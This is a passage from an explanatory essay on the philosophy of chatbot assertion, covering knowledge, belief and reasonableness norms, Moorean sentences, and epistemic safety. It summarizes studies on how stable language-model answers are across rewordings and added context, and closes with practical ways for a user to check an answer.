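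Perhaps someone else asserts things through the model, as a father does when he sends his young daughter to a shop with a message. Someone would then have to vouch for the message, and Williams and Bayne point out that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious candidate. Model B's developers presumably have no view on where Cavalli studied, and the writers who named Belmar didn't write this answer. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that such accounts leave nobody responsible for what a chatbot outputs. He thinks that either chatbots don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

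Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her parents ask what she did today is doing something like asserting, although she only partly understands words, other minds and the norms of conversation. They think chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion requires, though a different mix from the toddler's. This position seems the most reasonable, because most of the objections concern abilities that come in degrees. If it is right, nobody has fully vouched for "Belmar". If the user repeats that answer to a friend, however, she certainly makes an assertion, and whatever norms govern assertion apply to her.

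### Three norms and two models

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reviews the main proposals for when a speaker may assert something. Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm allows speakers to assert only what they know. A belief norm allows them to assert only what they believe, and some versions add that the belief must be justified. Jennifer Lackey's norm requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it.

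The knowledge norm explains why "How do you know?" is a fair response to someone who never mentioned knowing. It also explains why it seems wrong to state flatly, before the draw, that a particular ticket in a large lottery will lose. This is almost certain, but the speaker doesn't know it. Critics find the norm too strict, because a speaker with excellent evidence who turns out to be wrong seems to have done nothing improper. Defenders answer that she broke the norm but has an excuse.

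The table applies the three norms to unhedged answers such as "Arden", treating the models as speakers for the sake of argument. It assumes that the software picks the most likely word.

| Norm | Model A ("Arden" every time) | Model B ("Arden" or "Belmar") |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Fails, even if Arden is true | The false answer fails; the true one probably does too, because it depends on the wording |
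| Belief | Fails if belief takes more than a credence of 0.6 | Both answers pass if its beliefs are fragmented; one fails if it believes only the other |
| Reasonable to believe | Fails if the 60/40 split in the texts is the only evidence | Both answers fail on the same assumption |

Model A could meet all three norms with the weaker claim "probably Arden". Its flat answer is far less likely to be true than the assertion in the lottery case, where the odds in its favor can be a million to one.

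The belief norm is the easiest for Model B to meet, because a speaker with fragmented beliefs can sincerely contradict herself. Model B might even do better than Model A under a norm that requires the speaker to be certain, which some philosophers defend. Such norms concern the speaker's state of mind, so they protect the hearer only if that state responds to the evidence.

Lackey's norm doesn't require the speaker to believe what she asserts, so it may look better suited to machines. But it still depends on what would be reasonable *for the speaker* to believe, and it's unclear what this means if the speaker can't believe anything.

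Philosophers also disagree about whether assertion has a single norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes views on which the standard changes with the context, and notes that there is no settled account of what puts a norm of assertion in force. We seem to recognise an assertion before we judge it by any norm. This dispute matters little for Model A, because its flat answer does badly by all three norms.

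### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

Much of the evidence for these norms comes from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, because it often rains without my knowing, but it would be absurd for me to assert it. A common explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it.

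Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether language models understand what assertion requires. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 claims, such as "The side gate is closed", they wrote a Moorean sentence ("…, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("…, but that's okay") and a contradiction ("…, but it isn't"). The models had to judge whether a speaker called Robin made sense.

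Like people, every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. Paraphrasing the second half of the Moorean sentences, or inserting other words between the halves, didn't make any family of models accept them more often, so the models weren't just responding to a fixed string of words.

In another test, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to it. The table shows how much the classroom story changed the share of sentences the models accepted, in percentage points. The last row is a control in which Robin comments on a claim that isn't on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that").

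| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The models therefore distinguished reading from asserting. To find out how, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that Robin might be in. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what Robin had said. After hearing a sentence, a listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which the speaker would say it.

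In the most revealing situation, Robin has good evidence for a claim but believes the opposite. For example, engineers have shown that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't shake the feeling that it isn't. Under a justification norm she may say that it's safe, whereas under a belief norm she may say that it isn't. By every model's ratings, she may say that the skywalk isn't safe, except for one small K2 model whose ratings without reasoning were unclear. The Qwen, Gemma and Haiku ratings fitted the belief norm best, while those of the K2 models with reasoning fitted both norms equally well.

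Most models outside the K2 family also ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in this situation. Yet when they had to explain that sentence, they treated the same situation as a likely explanation. Models sometimes accepted a situation as an explanation for the Moorean sentence even though, by their own ratings, Robin would never say it there. They did this for 2% to 34% of such situations without reasoning, depending on the family, and for 27% to 58% with reasoning.

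Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a learned rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about the speaker. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. The mismatches are good evidence that the judgements don't come from a consistent picture of Robin. The evidence for a recalled rule is weaker, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. It would also help to know how well people's two sets of ratings match.

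The experiment concerns what Robin may say, so it doesn't show which norm governs a model's own answers. A model could judge correctly that Robin shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe and still name different universities to two users. Even if a model followed a belief norm itself, this wouldn't reassure its users much, because in the skywalk answer, Robin's belief takes priority over her evidence.

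### Luck in the wording

Suppose Cavalli did go to Arden. A user who asks Model B which university he attended gets the right answer, but she would have got a wrong one if she had asked where he took his degree. Her belief is true by a kind of luck that many philosophers say rules out knowledge. According to *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa defend the condition that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely.

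Read literally, this condition doesn't rule out the user's lucky belief. Arden is the right answer however she phrases her question, so she couldn't easily have believed "Arden" falsely. With another wording she would have believed "Belmar", which is a different claim. A lucky guess in arithmetic raises the same problem, since a true sum could never have been false. A better version of the condition requires that she couldn't easily have reached any false belief by the same method. Two of the five wordings lead to a false belief, so her belief is unsafe.

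The result then depends on what counts as the same method. "Ask Model B which university he attended" gives the right answer every time, while "ask Model B where he studied, in whatever words come to mind" fails on two wordings out of five. The broader description suits an ordinary user better, because she didn't choose her words for their accuracy. The narrower one would suit her if she had checked hundreds of Model B's answers and found that it was right whenever she asked about attendance.

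Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In one of their examples, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a party down the left road. One guest nearly came disguised as Michael, whom the host wants to avoid. If he had, Judy would have given him the same directions, but the host would have moved the party. The guest seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been wrong. This is a serious objection to safety as a general rule, but it doesn't show that Model B has knowledge. The guest could have been wrong because the party might have moved, whereas Model B's answer changes for a reason that has nothing to do with Cavalli, even though the fact stays the same.

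Model A gives the same answer under every wording, provided that the software always picks the most likely word. But it answers Arden only because most of the texts name Arden, and how easily it could have been wrong depends on how that majority arose. If the 100 mentions were drawn independently from a large body of texts in which 60% name Arden, Belmar would have the majority in fewer than 2% of such samples. If all 60 mentions of Arden go back to one careless obituary, a single slip by its writer would have made Model A wrong under every wording. The user can't tell from the answer how the majority arose.

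### Stability as a sign of truth

A user who can't see the training texts can still test how stable an answer is. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare the idea to cross-examination. They leave the question itself unchanged and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career. They draw 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added sentences, and compute

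C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P and P′ are the two distributions of answers and D is the distance between them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency. A score of 1 means that the added sentences made no difference.

They compared C3 with other signs of correctness in 16 models. The table gives average results on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that were right.

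| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding neutral sentences (C3) | 0.823 | 0.166 |
| Repeating the same prompt | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| Paraphrasing the question | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 |

Stability is clearly informative, but asking the model for its confidence was useless here. C3's advantage over repeating the question is small, though, at 0.03. Its lower calibration error may partly reflect that most answers on SimpleQA were wrong, which favours any method that gives lower scores. C3 also had the highest AUROC on the other five sets of questions, from 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems down to 0.597 on school statistics, where no method did much better than chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing does worse because paraphrases sometimes change the question's meaning.

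C3 can fail to detect conflicting facts. Model A's answers split 60/40 with or without the added sentence, so it scores 1 by this definition even when the software draws its answers at random. Model B also scores 1 if its answer depends only on the wording of the question, which the added sentence doesn't change. Repeating the question would reveal the conflict in Model A and rewording it would reveal the conflict in Model B, although both methods did slightly worse than C3 on average.

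### Errors that survive every test

Wu and colleagues also found questions, including a sizeable group in the statistics set, to which models gave stable but mostly wrong answers. They attribute these errors to misconceptions that the models may share because of their training.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports errors of this kind in stronger models. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. The best models answered about 97% correctly on the first attempt. Ku writes that when they got a question wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times, so a majority vote would not correct the error.

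His figures are less stark. GPT-5 got 28 questions wrong on its first attempt, and taking the majority of its five answers corrected 18 of them. Voting reduced the errors only from 30 to 21 for Claude Opus 4, and from 30 to 23 for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating a question therefore helps correct some errors, but in some strong models most of them remain. These questions test reasoning, so the proportions may differ for questions that test recall of facts.

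When sources conflict, we should expect errors that persist across different wordings. Training doesn't filter out a falsehood that many texts repeat consistently. If Cavalli actually went to Belmar, Model A is wrong under every wording. A stable answer is evidence that the texts mostly agreed, or that one claim had a clear enough majority. It is evidence of truth only to the extent that such majorities are usually right.

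### What a careful user can do

Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem because our ways of judging more familiar sources don't transfer easily to them. A person's hesitation, for instance, is often a useful warning, but Model B states wrong answers with as much certainty as right ones.

Rewording the question is the easiest check after repeating it. Each attempt should be in a new conversation, since a model may otherwise repeat its earlier answer, and the wordings should differ in their key words. A user who tries two of the five wordings at random has a 60% chance of getting conflicting answers from Model B, and with three the chance is 90%. If the software draws answers at random, asking Model A the same question five times reveals both universities 91% of the time.

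| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question in new conversations | Whether the answer changes by chance | Whether there is a rival claim that the software never picks |
| Reword it, using different key words | Whether the answer depends on the wording | Whether a stable answer is true |
| Ask whether accounts differ, and what each one claims | That there may be a rival claim to investigate | Whether sources agree, if the model names only one university |
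| Ask "How do you know?" | Which documents to look for | Whether the answer came from those documents, or whether they exist |
| Trace the reports to their origins | How many independent witnesses there are | Whether those witnesses were right |
| Check a university's records | Whether that university has a record of him | Errors or gaps in the records |

If a model mentions only one university, the sources may still disagree, since even the best model in the tests by Pan and colleagues often left out a rival answer. A model may also invent the rival claims it does mention.

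If the user can't check the model's answer elsewhere, she can still report it without vouching for it, by saying "A chatbot gave me Arden however I asked." If Cavalli's degree matters to her, for example because she is about to hire him, she should write to both universities. A registrar can look up whether Cavalli enrolled, and the result doesn't depend on how many people have written that he did.
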